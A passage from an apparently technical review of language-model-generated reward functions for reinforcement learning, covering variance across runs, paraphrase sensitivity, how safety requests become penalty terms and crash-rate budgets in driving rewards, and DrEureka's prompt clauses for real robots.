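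Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. With the fuller prompt and a new reward for each of ten runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 99.5% on DoorKey, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On the harder KeyCorridor, it averaged 62.7%, with a standard deviation of 39.9 points. Claude Opus 5 did better on KeyCorridor, averaging 84.2% with a standard deviation of 21.8 points.

These are measures of success, however, and two rewards can differ in what they ask for and still both get the agent to the goal. A direct measure would compare the rewards themselves. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, comes close. Mo's system has the model write each term of a reward several times and gives the term an uncertainty score:

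U = 1 − max(similarity of the text, similarity of the meaning)

where a second model estimates the similarity of meaning. Terms with a high U get rewritten. Mo reports that this step cut the training needed by 20%, but gives no figures for U, so the paper doesn't show how often the versions disagreed. The formula also has a blind spot. Because it takes the larger of the two similarities, code that looks alike counts as certain. The two pitch settings from Yu and colleagues, 90° and 0°, differ by a few characters in an otherwise similar line, so U would probably be low in exactly the case where the robot's posture is at stake.

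Other code that language models write varies in this way too. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers asked a model for a program that simulates a small environment, sending the same request 50 times, and 36% of the programs were exactly right. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites evidence that repeated requests produce different code even when random sampling is turned off and the model always takes the most likely next word.

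### The same wish, worded differently

Users can also phrase the same request in many ways. There appears to be no published test of how much rephrasing an instruction changes the generated reward code. The closest evidence comes from models that watch a robot and score it directly. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had such models rate progress from 1 to 5 in 2,390 recordings of real robots. Each recording came with about nine paraphrases of its instruction. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that at least one of three language models objected to. Two of those three were also among the models tested.

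In one case, a model scored the same recording 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Jeung and colleagues counted how often a recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) across paraphrases of its task description. With GPT-5.1, this happened for 15% of recordings when the paraphrases only swapped in synonyms, and for 30% when they switched between describing the action and the end result. The figures were 5% and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 48% and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

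With nine paraphrases, a single odd score is enough to count against a model, so these rates exaggerate the risk from any one rewording. A single paraphrase reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict 4% to 10% of the time, which is still a lot for sentences that mean the same thing. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help. Small models trained to score robots did much better, with contradictions on 3% to 11% of recordings.

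It is hard to say whether reward code would be more or less fragile. The model reads the instruction when it writes the code, and the same formula then scores every attempt. This keeps its reading consistent between attempts, but an odd interpretation would affect the entire training run. The earlier result with synonyms for "stubborn" is only mildly reassuring, because the examples and explanations stayed the same and conveyed most of the meaning, whereas a bare one-line instruction includes neither. Jeung and colleagues found that averaging scores over several paraphrases made the scores steadier and more accurate. Someone could try a similar approach with code by generating rewards from several wordings and looking at where they differ.

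### Richer descriptions

One remedy is to give the model a fuller description. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a second copy of GPT-4 expand the user's description before the rewards were written, listing the objects, their goal states, the starting conditions and what might happen after the goal. On its own, this improved rewards only marginally in tests on four tasks with a pair of robot hands. Those tasks come from the benchmark whose descriptions were already fairly long, so expanding a one-line instruction might help more.

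When the second GPT-4 expanded the description, it also saw the expert's code for judging success and had to remove contradictions between the expert and the user. If the two wanted different things, the expanded description could end up closer to the expert's test than to what the user wanted.

Keeping track of the variables helped more. Heng and colleagues added a table of how often earlier rewards had used each variable and how well those rewards had performed, and encouraged the model to try promising variables it had neglected. Success on a door-closing task rose from 0.37 to 0.59. The model's first choice of variables was apparently too narrow, and a longer task description hadn't fixed that.

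More information about the environment can even make results worse. In Wang and colleagues' games, the rewards could use a running text description of events. When the researchers removed it, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, while success on DoorKey barely changed. The rise may be partly luck, since each version had only five runs and the results were very uneven. But the generated code also suggests a plausible reason. Haiku sometimes wrote over-specific rules around the event text when it was available, and without it, the rewards relied more on the agent's position and what it was carrying.

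## How "safely" is turned into a formula

A designer who worries about what an instruction leaves out can add "safely" to it, as in "open the cabinet door safely". The word indicates that some outcomes are unacceptable, but not which ones or how unacceptable they are. A reward function has to specify both, with a term for each outcome and a number for each term.

### What "safely" can mean

Someone who asks a robot to work safely may have at least five things in mind. Reward code offers terms for most of them, though few of the terms measure the thing itself. (Torque is the turning force of a motor, and jerk is how abruptly acceleration changes.)

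| What the designer may mean | Terms that reward code usually offers | What has no term |
|---|---|---|
| No harm to people | Collision costs, speed caps, penalties for getting close | How badly someone is hurt, and any harm at all if the simulator contains no people |
| No damage to objects | Collision costs, limits on contact force | Whatever the simulator doesn't treat as breakable, such as the vase |
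| No damage to the robot | Penalties on torque, jerk and changes of action; joint limits | Slow wear, unless someone models it |
| No falls | A bonus for staying up, a penalty for a low or tilted torso | What the robot lands on |
| Reliable behaviour in new conditions | None | All of it |

The last row has no term because a reward scores one moment in one simulated world, while reliability depends on how a policy performs across many worlds. A designer has to pursue reliability in other ways, such as varying the friction during training. DrEureka, the system described in the next section, also gives this task to a language model.

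Torque, jerk and joint limits are the easiest terms to write, since robot simulators generally track them, but they mainly protect the robot. An arm can move smoothly, with modest torques, and still push a glass off the table.

Driving researchers have a richer set of terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for jerk, driving on the sidewalk and a short time to collision (the seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed). But a single collision penalty usually covers several kinds of harm. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest splitting it into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the car itself. Some rewards draw some distinctions between collisions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive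 Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) scales the penalty by the speed of the impact.

### A price or a limit

Once a harm has a term, there are two ways to use it. A penalty puts a price on the harm, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[task reward] − λ × E[harm]

where E is an average over runs and λ is the price. A constraint sets a limit d instead, and training maximises E[task reward] subject to E[harm] ≤ d. Under a penalty, enough extra progress can always pay for more harm. Under a constraint, no amount of progress can pay for harm above the limit.

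Penalties and constraints are closely related, because a common way to enforce a limit is to keep raising λ during training until the harm falls to d. A designer who sets d chooses the crash rate directly, instead of setting λ and finding out the crash rate after training. With a constraint, though, there may be no policy that meets the limit, and harm below the limit is not penalized.

In a system like Eureka, the language model writes only the reward function, so it can penalise unsafe behaviour but can't impose a limit on it. This is still true when the safety terms are written separately. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) keep the task's own reward and generate extra rewards for how the agent should behave, including safety requirements. Training then maximises the sum, so the agent can still give up reward on one part to gain more on the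 other.

Even with a penalty for collisions, a robot that hits things can score higher than one that doesn't. Suppose each metre of progress adds 1 to the score and each collision subtracts 10. In a one-minute run, a cautious policy covers 300 metres without hitting anything and scores 300. A faster policy covers 360 metres with an average of c collisions, so its average score is 360 − 10c, which is above 300 whenever c is below 6. With five collisions a minute, for example, it scores 310.

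Many simulators end the run at the first collision, which makes crashing more expensive. If the fast policy crashes on a share q of its runs, halfway through on average, its expected score is

360 × (1 − q) + (180 − 10) × q = 360 − 190q

It beats the cautious policy's 300 as long as q is below 60/190, or about 32%. A crash removes 190 points, of which 180 are lost progress and only 10 are the penalty. Raising the penalty tenfold, to 100, therefore lowers the acceptable crash rate only to about 21%. Lowering it to one run in 10,000 would require a penalty of about 600,000.

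### Reading the accepted crash rate out of a reward

Knox and colleagues developed a way to do this kind of calculation for any driving reward, and applied it to rewards that people had written for published research. They looked closely at ten papers, and the calculation was possible for nine. In three of those nine, the penalty for a collision was exactly 10.

The method compares three drives: one that reaches the destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one where the car stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the successful drive first, the parked car second and the crash last. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash above staying parked. In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 and a collision that wrecks the car subtracts 0.00002. Driving half a kilometre and then crashing scores 501, and staying parked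 scores 0.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. Write G for the total reward of a drive. There is some probability of success p at which the reward is indifferent between staying parked and taking the gamble of driving:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives the number of successful drives per crash, p/(1 − p). The distance driven per crash is then (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of the route, where the 0.5 counts the drive that ended in the crash as half finished. If a success is worth 10, staying parked −5 and a crash −10, then p is 0.25, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as there is more than one success for every three crashes. On a one-kilometre route, that threshold is one crash every 0.83 km.

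The stricter of the two rewards came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v. On a 40-metre route, a successful drive scores about −31 and a crash about −2,340. The reward also subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, so staying parked until the two-minute time limit scores −120. This gives a p of 0.96, or one collision per 1.02 km. Despite the large collision penalty, the reward permits crashes this often because the routes are short and staying parked loses so many points.

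The other reward that passed, for crossing intersections, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for arriving. Under this reward, a collision every 0.11 km is acceptable. A reward for urban driving that failed the first check also subtracts 10 for a collision, but a car driving at the highest-scoring speed gains nearly 5 every tenth of a second, so it makes up for a crash in about 0.2 seconds. The size of a collision penalty therefore means little unless you know how much everything else in the reward adds or subtracts.

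For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rates of American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenagers. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would be acceptable.

One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds. The test also measures how much crashing a reward permits, not how often the trained cars crashed. A policy can crash much less than its reward permits, since crashes also cut short the progress it is rewarded for.

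Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, since an agent that crashes constantly early in training may learn from a high penalty that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues respond that designers can instead start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, or start training from a policy that already drives fairly well. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the results looked good.

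This is a low baseline for generated rewards, because a language model could match the published human rewards and still penalize a crash far too little. None of the studies below reports this test for its generated weights, although the test needs only the reward function and a few assumptions about the route.

### "Conservative", "late" and "dizzy"

Human designers often keep style and safety separate. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) use a language model to sort a passenger's request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and to explain the car's behaviour, but they wrote the reward for each category themselves. The comfort reward halves the weight on speed and adds a penalty of jerk squared, but it keeps the fast reward's collision penalty and weight on time to collision. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning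 for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly keeps a core driving reward that passengers' preferences can't change.

When a language model sets the numbers, this separation can disappear. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, had GPT-4o-mini adjust a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, for a simulated car. People had written the terms. The model chose a target speed and gave each of six terms a weight from 1 to 10, based on what the passenger said. The collision part of the cost combines a price with something close to a limit:

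w₁ × P + w₂ × [P > 0.05]

P is the predicted probability of a collision, and the bracket is 1 when P exceeds 5% and 0 otherwise. The model could change w₁ but not w₂, which was very large. These are some of its choices:

| What the passenger said | Weight on keeping to the target speed | Weight on gentle acceleration | Weight on collision risk | Target speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 m/s |
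| "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic." (after asking to go "super fast") | 6 | 3 | 7 | 15 m/s |
| "I am running late." | 7 | 3 | 6 | 15 m/s |
| "We are very late, please be quick." (next message) | 9 | 2 | 5 | 20 m/s |

The choices are sensible on the whole. A dizzy passenger needs a gentle ride, and the model gave its highest weights, 7 out of 10, to gentle acceleration and to avoiding sudden changes of steering. The last two rows are more worrying. The passenger only became more insistent about being late, but the model raised the weight on speed and lowered the weight on collision risk, so the weight on risk relative to speed fell by about a third. The passenger never agreed to more risk, though someone in a hurry may well accept a bit more.

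Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also built a version in which the passenger reads a plain-English description of each change before confirming it. For the late passenger, the description said that the car would "still keep an eye on safety". A passenger can catch a misunderstood request this way, but the description doesn't give the new penalty for a collision.

The weights also did not reliably predict how the car drove. For "Be conservative", the model lowered the weight on speed to 4 and raised the weights on gentle acceleration and gentle steering to 6. In a simulated merge into traffic, the car averaged 3.14 m/s, slower than with any other request. But its average acceleration, 0.28 m/s², was as high as for the passenger who was very late, and it steered more abruptly than for the dizzy passenger. The test covered one traffic scene, in which the surrounding cars kept every version below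 4 m/s, so it is weak evidence of how a target speed of 20 m/s would affect driving on an open road.

A second test used descriptions of the situation instead of requests. One said that the car had safely joined its lane and that "No immediate collision risk is present." GPT-4o-mini chose weights that favored quick acceleration. When the researchers used those weights before the car had merged, when the description was still false, the car collided with another vehicle despite the very large w₂. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues attribute the crash to the description, which led the model to give collision risk too little priority.

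Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, gave a language model control over the safety margin itself. GPT-5 read an instruction in a conservative, neutral or aggressive style, together with a description of the traffic, and filled in the reward

R = w_s × [time to collision is above a threshold] + w_e × exp(−α × |speed − preferred speed|) + w_c × [steering and acceleration are within limits]

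where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and α sets how quickly the speed term falls off. GPT-5 proposed the three weights, the thresholds and the preferred speed, within upper bounds for each style, and human experts then revised them. Aggressive instructions got a higher w_e and a lower threshold for time to collision.

The safety term penalizes every violation equally, so a car 0.1 seconds from a collision loses as much as one just under the threshold. For comparison, Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained a version with fixed weights of 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for speed and 0.30 for comfort. In that version, the reward for driving at exactly the preferred speed can offset the whole penalty for being too close.

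They checked the results in simulation, ending each route at the first collision. Under conservative instructions the car averaged 6.2 m/s and completed 71.6% of routes, compared with 7.7 m/s and 67.4% under aggressive ones. With the fixed weights, both styles averaged about 7.8 m/s and completed about 71% of routes, so changing the safety thresholds had little effect unless the weights changed too. Five people also watched clips and rated how well the driving matched the instruction, how smooth it was and how safe it seemed. Their scores ranged from 7.2 to 9.3 out of 10. This is good evidence that the styles are recognisable, but the experts' revisions make it hard to say how much of the result comes from GPT-5's interpretation of "conservative".

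These systems mostly translate "conservative" as "slower". For example, *Drive As You Like* (2025) uses rewards for its conservative style that directly favour lower speeds and gentler acceleration. Slower driving is often safer, but joining a motorway too slowly is dangerous.

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in small open models that scored a car's actions from 0 to 10 during training. The prompt asked the models to put avoiding collisions first and to keep to about 30 m/s if that was safe. In one set-up, half the reward came from the language model's score and half from the simulator. With Gemma3-12B as the scorer, the trained car finished 99% of its highway runs without a collision, at about 22.6 m/s. With Qwen3-14B and the same prompt, it finished 57% at about 27.8 m/s. Without a language model, the figures were 89% and 26.8 m/s.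 The choice of model therefore changed how the car traded speed against safety. The simulator probably made the cautious car look safer than it was, because faster traffic pulled away and left it on an emptier road. These are small models from 2025, and Anvar and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so some of the gap may be luck.

### Vague standards of conduct

Some instructions ask for good conduct without naming any harm. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote reward code for a racing game from a deliberately vague request to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". To judge whether the trained drivers were good sports, the researchers measured how long each car spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They set the limits at the worst figures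 from five training runs of GT Sophy, an expert-designed agent that outraces top human players.

In the evaluation, a driver that broke either limit counted as finishing last. When a person commented on the best driver after each round, all ten runs of the system produced a driver within the limits. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three did. GPT-4o could evidently write a reward for clean racing, but it usually failed to do so without a person's comments. The limits also defined sportsmanship narrowly, since a driver that forced its rivals to brake without ever touching them would pass.

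### From requirements to numerical targets

The racing researchers chose their limits after the language model had read the request. Xie, Xu and colleagues, in *ERFSL*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, put the numbers first. Their task was to have several underwater robots collect data from sensors without bumping into each other or wasting energy. The method works in four steps:

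1. It turns each user requirement into a numerical target. The safety requirement becomes "Collision should be reduced to zero."
2. A language model writes one reward term for each requirement.
3. A second prompt, the "reward critic", tests each term separately and corrects it. In the example that Xie, Xu and colleagues print, the critic objects that the safety term gives the robots no continuous guidance, and adds a reward for keeping a safe distance.
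4. The model proposes five sets of weights, trains with them, compares the results with the targets and adjusts the weights until the targets are met.

One example uses weights of −50 for safety, 100 for performance and −0.1 for energy. These weights still trade safety off against the other terms, but the system can use the target to detect when a penalty is too low. This resembles enforcing a limit by raising λ, with a language model making the adjustments.

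GPT-4o's first weights often met the requirements, and on average it needed 0.4 rounds of adjustment. When the researchers deliberately made the energy weight 500 times too large, GPT-4o needed 5.2 rounds and the smaller GPT-4o mini needed 8.6. Each figure is an average of only five trials on one task.

The first step also shows users how the language model interpreted "safely". Few users could say whether −50 is the right weight, but anyone can read "zero collisions" and object that they were also worried about stirring up the seabed. They have to think of that worry themselves, however, because the target doesn't mention it.

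Testing also cannot establish that a policy's collision rate is zero. If a policy completes n independent runs without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be about one crash in every 33 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, all in conditions like those the robot will meet.

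## Adding safety and realism clauses to the prompt in DrEureka

Almost all the policies described so far ran only in simulators. A policy that works there can still fail on a real robot, because no simulator reproduces friction, motors and collisions exactly. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot is called sim-to-real transfer.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka to real robots in *DrEureka*, partly by adding a few sentences to the prompt. These sentences combine a request for safe, smooth or stable behaviour (the safety clause) with a statement that the policy will run on real hardware (the realism clause). The paper includes the prompts, the reward code that GPT-4 wrote from them, and the results on real robots, so readers can trace single phrases from the prompt to the robot's behaviour.

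### From the simulator to the robot

Nobody knows the exact friction under a robot's feet or the exact strength of its motors. Domain randomization therefore trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different physics. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work with the real values.

In a small example from *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone learns to balance a pole. One policy trained with fixed physics, and a second trained while the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. The second policy scored slightly lower during training (398 against 428) but higher in 1,000 test runs with varied physics (643 against 440). The test runs were also simulated, so they show that the policy tolerates variation but don't show whether it transfers to a real drone.

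With a real robot, the reward design problem changes. Eureka looks for a reward R that maximises F(A(M, R)), the score of the trained policy in the simulator M. DrEureka looks for R and a set of physics ranges T that maximise

F\*(A(M, T, R))

where F\* is the policy's score in the real world. The search can't compute F\*, because training happens entirely in simulation. DrEureka therefore works in stages:

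1. Eureka's loop writes a reward from the instruction and the added clauses, and trains an initial policy with normal physics.
2. A script tests this policy under altered physics, changing one parameter at a time. For each parameter, it records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still performs well.
3. GPT-4 receives these limits and chooses which parameters to vary and how widely. It does this 16 times independently.
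4. The researchers train a policy on each of the 16 choices and test them all on the real robot.

Ma and colleagues used three tasks. In the main task, the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motors, had to run at 2 m/s along a five-metre track. In the cube task, a robot hand had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds without sensing where the cube was. In the "walking globe" task, the Go1 had to balance on a yoga ball.

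### Why the safety request goes into the prompt

Eureka doesn't account for the robot running outside the simulator. Simulated motors don't burn out, so a policy can often score higher by overstraining them or moving unnaturally. As a result, the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

People who write rewards for real robots by hand usually include such terms. *GeCCo* (2025), which describes a controller for legged robots, uses several smoothing terms and cites earlier evidence that they matter for transfer. Some of its penalties start at zero and grow as training gets harder.

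Ma and colleagues put the safety request in the prompt instead of adding penalties like these to Eureka's finished reward. The language model then writes all the terms together, and they hypothesise that it will balance them better. They object that penalties added afterwards have to be chosen by hand, without accounting for how they interact with the existing terms, and that too large a penalty may make the robot so cautious that it hardly does the task.

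The point about interaction is strong, because the terms of generated rewards can differ enormously in size, as the speed and height terms of Eureka's humanoid did. A penalty that suited one reward could be negligible in another. The point about manual work is weaker, because the clause for the running task is itself a hand-written list of things to reward or penalise. Ma and colleagues did not compare the clause with penalties added afterwards, so their hypothesis about balance remains untested.

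### Three different clauses

The three prompts differ in how much they leave to the model.

| Task | General requests | Specific requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Running | The policy should be "as steady and stable as possible" | Torso near a height of 0.34 m; torso level; smooth leg movements; small changes between commands; joints away from their limits |
| Turning a cube | The policy should be "smooth and steady" | Cube in the palm and hardly drifting; no drops; fingers near their starting positions; about 0.25 radians per second, though faster is acceptable |
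| Walking on a ball | The model should put "safety, robustness, and feasibility over performance" | Torso at least two ball radii up; penalties for jittery or fast actions; small weights on such penalties; a weight near 0.00001 on torque, if the reward uses torque |

All three also tell the model that the policy will run in the real world. None mentions people or nearby objects. Of the meanings of "safely" in the previous section, these clauses mainly cover falls and damage to the robot. The running tests scored policies only on speed and distance, although Ma and colleagues also recorded the robot's hip torque for some policies.

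The cube prompt sets a limit of about 0.25 radians (14 degrees) per second "for safety". In a caption, however, Ma and colleagues explain that they chose this limit because the simulator sometimes reported wildly wrong rotation speeds. The prompt did not give GPT-4 this reason.

The limit also had little effect on the reward. For a rotation speed ω in the right direction, GPT-4's code gives a reward of ω up to 0.25, and above that

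0.25 + 1 − exp(0.25 − ω)

The reward in the printed code keeps rising with speed, at first as steeply as before. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 radians per second raises it from 0.25 to 0.47. This contradicts the caption, which also says that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning faster than 0.25 radians per second. The caption's claim is true only of the score used for selection, which stops rising at that speed. The prompt said that faster rotation was acceptable, and GPT-4 wrote a reward that encourages it.

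On the real hand, DrEureka's best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds without dropping it. This is 0.47 radians per second, nearly twice the speed in the clause. A policy trained with a human-written reward and human-chosen physics ranges turned it 3.24 radians and also never dropped it. DrEureka's 16 policies averaged 4.67 radians but held the cube for an average of only 16.3 seconds.

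Other parts of the cube clause correspond more directly to the code, which penalises drifting, drops and fingers far from their starting positions. The code has no separate term for the requested "smooth" policy. Unlike the human-written reward, the generated one doesn't penalise torque or the work done by the motors.

### From the running clause to the code

For running, GPT-4 wrote a reward that multiplies five factors:

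R = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|z − 0.34|) × exp(−5‖g − g₀‖) × J × exp(−0.1‖a − a′‖)

Here v is the forward speed and z the height of the torso. The direction of gravity relative to the robot's body is g, and g₀ is that direction when the torso is level. J is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The current motor commands are a, and those from one step earlier are a′. The double bars denote the overall size of a difference.

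| Words in the prompt | Factor in the code |
|---|---|
| Run at "exactly 2.0 m/s" (the task itself) | exp(−\|v − 2\|) |
| Torso near a height of 0.34 | exp(−5\|z − 0.34\|) |
| Orientation "perpendicular to gravity" | exp(−5‖g − g₀‖) |
| "Avoid the DOF limits" (the joint limits) | J |
| "Move smoothly" and "minimal action rate" | exp(−0.1‖a − a′‖) |
| "As steady and stable as possible" | None of its own |
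| Trained in simulation, deployed in the real world | None |

Every factor in the reward code addresses something mentioned in the prompt. GPT-4 chose how to combine the factors and how heavily to weight each one, which determined how much each fault reduces the reward relative to the others. Running 0.3 m/s too slowly, holding the torso 6 cm too low, and tilting by about 3.4 degrees each cut the reward by 26%. The designers gave a target height but didn't specify how much missing it should reduce the reward.

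Multiplying also makes the joint-limit factor much stricter than a penalty. If any joint goes past its limit, the reward for that instant is zero, however well the robot is running. This still isn't a true limit as described in the previous section, because a policy could go past a joint limit for a few instants to gain more reward later.

The human-written reward for the same robot adds up 12 terms. Five of them match GPT-4's factors: speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smooth commands. The other seven cover the rate of turning, vertical movement, rocking, collisions, torque, joint acceleration and the time each foot spends in the air.

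So the clause is in effect a plain-English version of part of an expert's reward. Its author evidently knew how high this robot's torso should be and which faults to guard against. That knowledge was enough for the generated reward to match the longer, human-written one on the real robot, with average speeds of 1.35 m/s and 1.32 m/s respectively under the same human-chosen physics ranges. The human-written reward made little progress in simulation without a training schedule that gradually raised the target speed, whereas GPT-4's reward worked with a fixed target.

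### The same task without the clause

Ma and colleagues also ran the reward search with only the instruction to run forward at exactly 2.0 m/s. To isolate the effect on the reward, they trained both versions without domain randomization.

| | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With the clause | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without the clause | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |

Without the clause, the simulated robot ran with three of its feet and its hip dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. Someone comparing only the simulated speeds would still have chosen this policy.

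The reward that GPT-4 wrote for the bare instruction was

R = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25‖a − a′‖ − 0.25‖ω‖

where ω is now the rate at which the torso is rotating in any direction. GPT-4's default reading of the instruction therefore already included smooth commands and a steady body, although nobody had asked for either. But ω measures how fast the torso rotates, not how far it leans. A robot that slides along at a constant tilt loses nothing, and no term depends on the height of its torso.

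To compare the rewards, suppose one policy runs upright at 1.7 m/s with its torso at 0.34 m, another drags itself along at 2.0 m/s with its torso at 0.20 m, and the two are equal on every other reward term. The 0.20 m is invented, since the paper doesn't give the dragging robot's height.

| | Upright at 1.7 m/s | Dragging at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the clause | exp(−0.3) = 0.74 | exp(−5 × 0.14) = 0.50 |
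| Reward without the clause | exp(−0.3²/2) = 0.96 | 1.00 |

The upright policy scores about 50% more than the dragging policy under the reward written with the clause, but slightly less under the reward written without it. The height factor alone makes this difference. On the first reward's speed factor, the dragging policy scores 1.00 and the upright policy 0.74, and the dragging policy would still score higher overall if its torso stayed above 0.28 m. Torso height has no effect on the reward written without the clause.

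The human-written reward is also higher for the upright policy than for the dragging one, as it should be. If it uses the same target height, its speed and height terms add up to 0.014 for the upright policy and 0.008 for the dragging one.

In practice, the other terms would differ between the two policies. Without the clause, the dragging policy scores only 0.044 higher, so it would score lower than the upright one if its torso rotated about 0.18 radians per second faster. But a robot with its hip on the ground may well rock less than one that trots, and then the rotation penalty, which is meant to keep the body steady, would widen the dragging policy's lead.

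The experiment is good evidence that a reward can include smoothness and still train a useless gait. However, the gap between 1.21 and 0.0 is a poor estimate of the clause's average effect. Each row in the results describes a single final reward, trained with three random seeds, and rewards written from the same prompt can differ widely, as they did for the grid game DoorKey. Another search without the clause might have produced a height term, and another search with it might have weighted the terms badly. Still, the cause of the failure closely fits the missing terms. Ma and colleagues did not run this comparison for the cube or the ball.

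### What the general wording produced

The prompt for walking on the ball relies most on general words. Its final reward has four terms:

- 1.5 × exp((z − 2r)/7) while the torso's height z is at least twice the ball's radius r, and 0 otherwise;
- 2 × exp(−d/5), averaged over the feet, where d is a foot's distance from the top of the ball;
- minus the average change in the motor commands;
- minus 0.3 times the average size of the motor commands.

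The terms for height and foot position hardly vary while the robot is on the ball. Moving a foot 20 cm further from the top lowers its term by about 4%. Together, these terms add roughly 3.5 to the reward at every instant the robot stays up, so the full reward is close to one for staying on the ball and moving gently.

The penalties follow the prompt's more concrete instruction to penalise "jittery or fast actions that may burn out the motors". The reward has no separate terms for "robustness" or "feasibility". DrEureka relies on the physics ranges for reliability in new conditions.

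The reward has no torque term either. The prompt explains how to scale one but makes it optional, and GPT-4 left it out. The penalty on large commands is only a partial substitute, because the commands are target positions for the joints, and a motor can produce high torque against an obstacle while its target stays close to the normal pose. The reward therefore protects only indirectly against burnt-out motors, the one specific kind of damage the prompt names.

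The prompt's instructions are also in tension, because they put safety above performance but ask for small weights on the penalties that keep movements gentle. GPT-4 started with a weight of 0.1 on smooth commands, raised it to 0.5 in the revision that the paper prints, and ended at 1.0. That revision also changed the height term, and the average score during training rose from 115 to 407. Gentle movement helps a robot stay on a ball, so there was no reason to drop the safety terms in this task.

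Some of the safety in the tests on a real ball came from measures outside the reward. In the laboratory, where the robot balanced for 15.4 seconds on average, a person held it by a horizontal strap that kept it within the available space without holding it up. Outdoors, where it once kept going for more than four minutes, its controls limited its speed.

### "Steady and safe" without measured ranges

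The physics ranges provide another test of general safety wording. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the running task's ranges, they told it that the robot should remain "steady and safe in the real world". They repeated the request with the same wording but less information about the physics. The reward was the same each time.

| How the ranges were chosen | Average real speed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the measured limits | 1.66 m/s |
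| GPT-4, given only very wide default limits | 0.08 m/s |
| GPT-4, given only the names of the parameters | 0.09 m/s |
| At random within the measured limits | 0.98 m/s |

In each of the two versions without measured limits, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous. Many immediately triggered the robot's automatic power cut-off, and Ma and colleagues counted all 15 as 0 m/s. An average of 0.09 m/s over 16 policies therefore comes from a single policy that ran at about 1.4 m/s.

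Measuring the limits helped because the defaults were very wide. They let the robot's centre of mass shift by up to 10 metres in either direction, while the measured limits allowed 10 centimetres. GPT-4 could choose narrower limits than the defaults, but it evidently didn't know enough about this robot to choose well, even when the prompt asked for safety and the reward already worked. Random choices within the measured limits did far better than GPT-4's choices without those limits.

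GPT-4's knowledge helped once it had the limits, as the gap between 1.66 and 0.98 shows. In one printed example, it narrowed the friction range from 0–10 to 0.5–5 to cover surfaces such as tiles and grass. It also kept changes in gravity small, commenting that they could stand for minor slopes. This suggests that a language model can apply common sense to measurements more reliably than it can do without them. But these results come from GPT-4, and a current model may know more plausible values for a common robot.

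Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 that the simulated ball was rigid but the real one was hollow and bouncy. GPT-4 proposed wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounciness, with the explanation that they would prepare the robot for a deformable ball. This realism clause is more informative than "deployed in the real world" because it specifies one way the simulator differs from reality. Ma and colleagues did not test how much the clause helped.

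The full system averaged 1.66 m/s on the laboratory track across all 16 choices of physics ranges, compared with 1.32 m/s for the human-designed reward and ranges. The best policy reached 1.83 m/s, but the average is the fairer comparison because the researchers could identify the best policy only after trying all 16 on the robot. With the same reward but no randomization, the robot ran at 1.21 m/s. The clause was enough to get the robot walking, and randomization accounts for the remaining gain.

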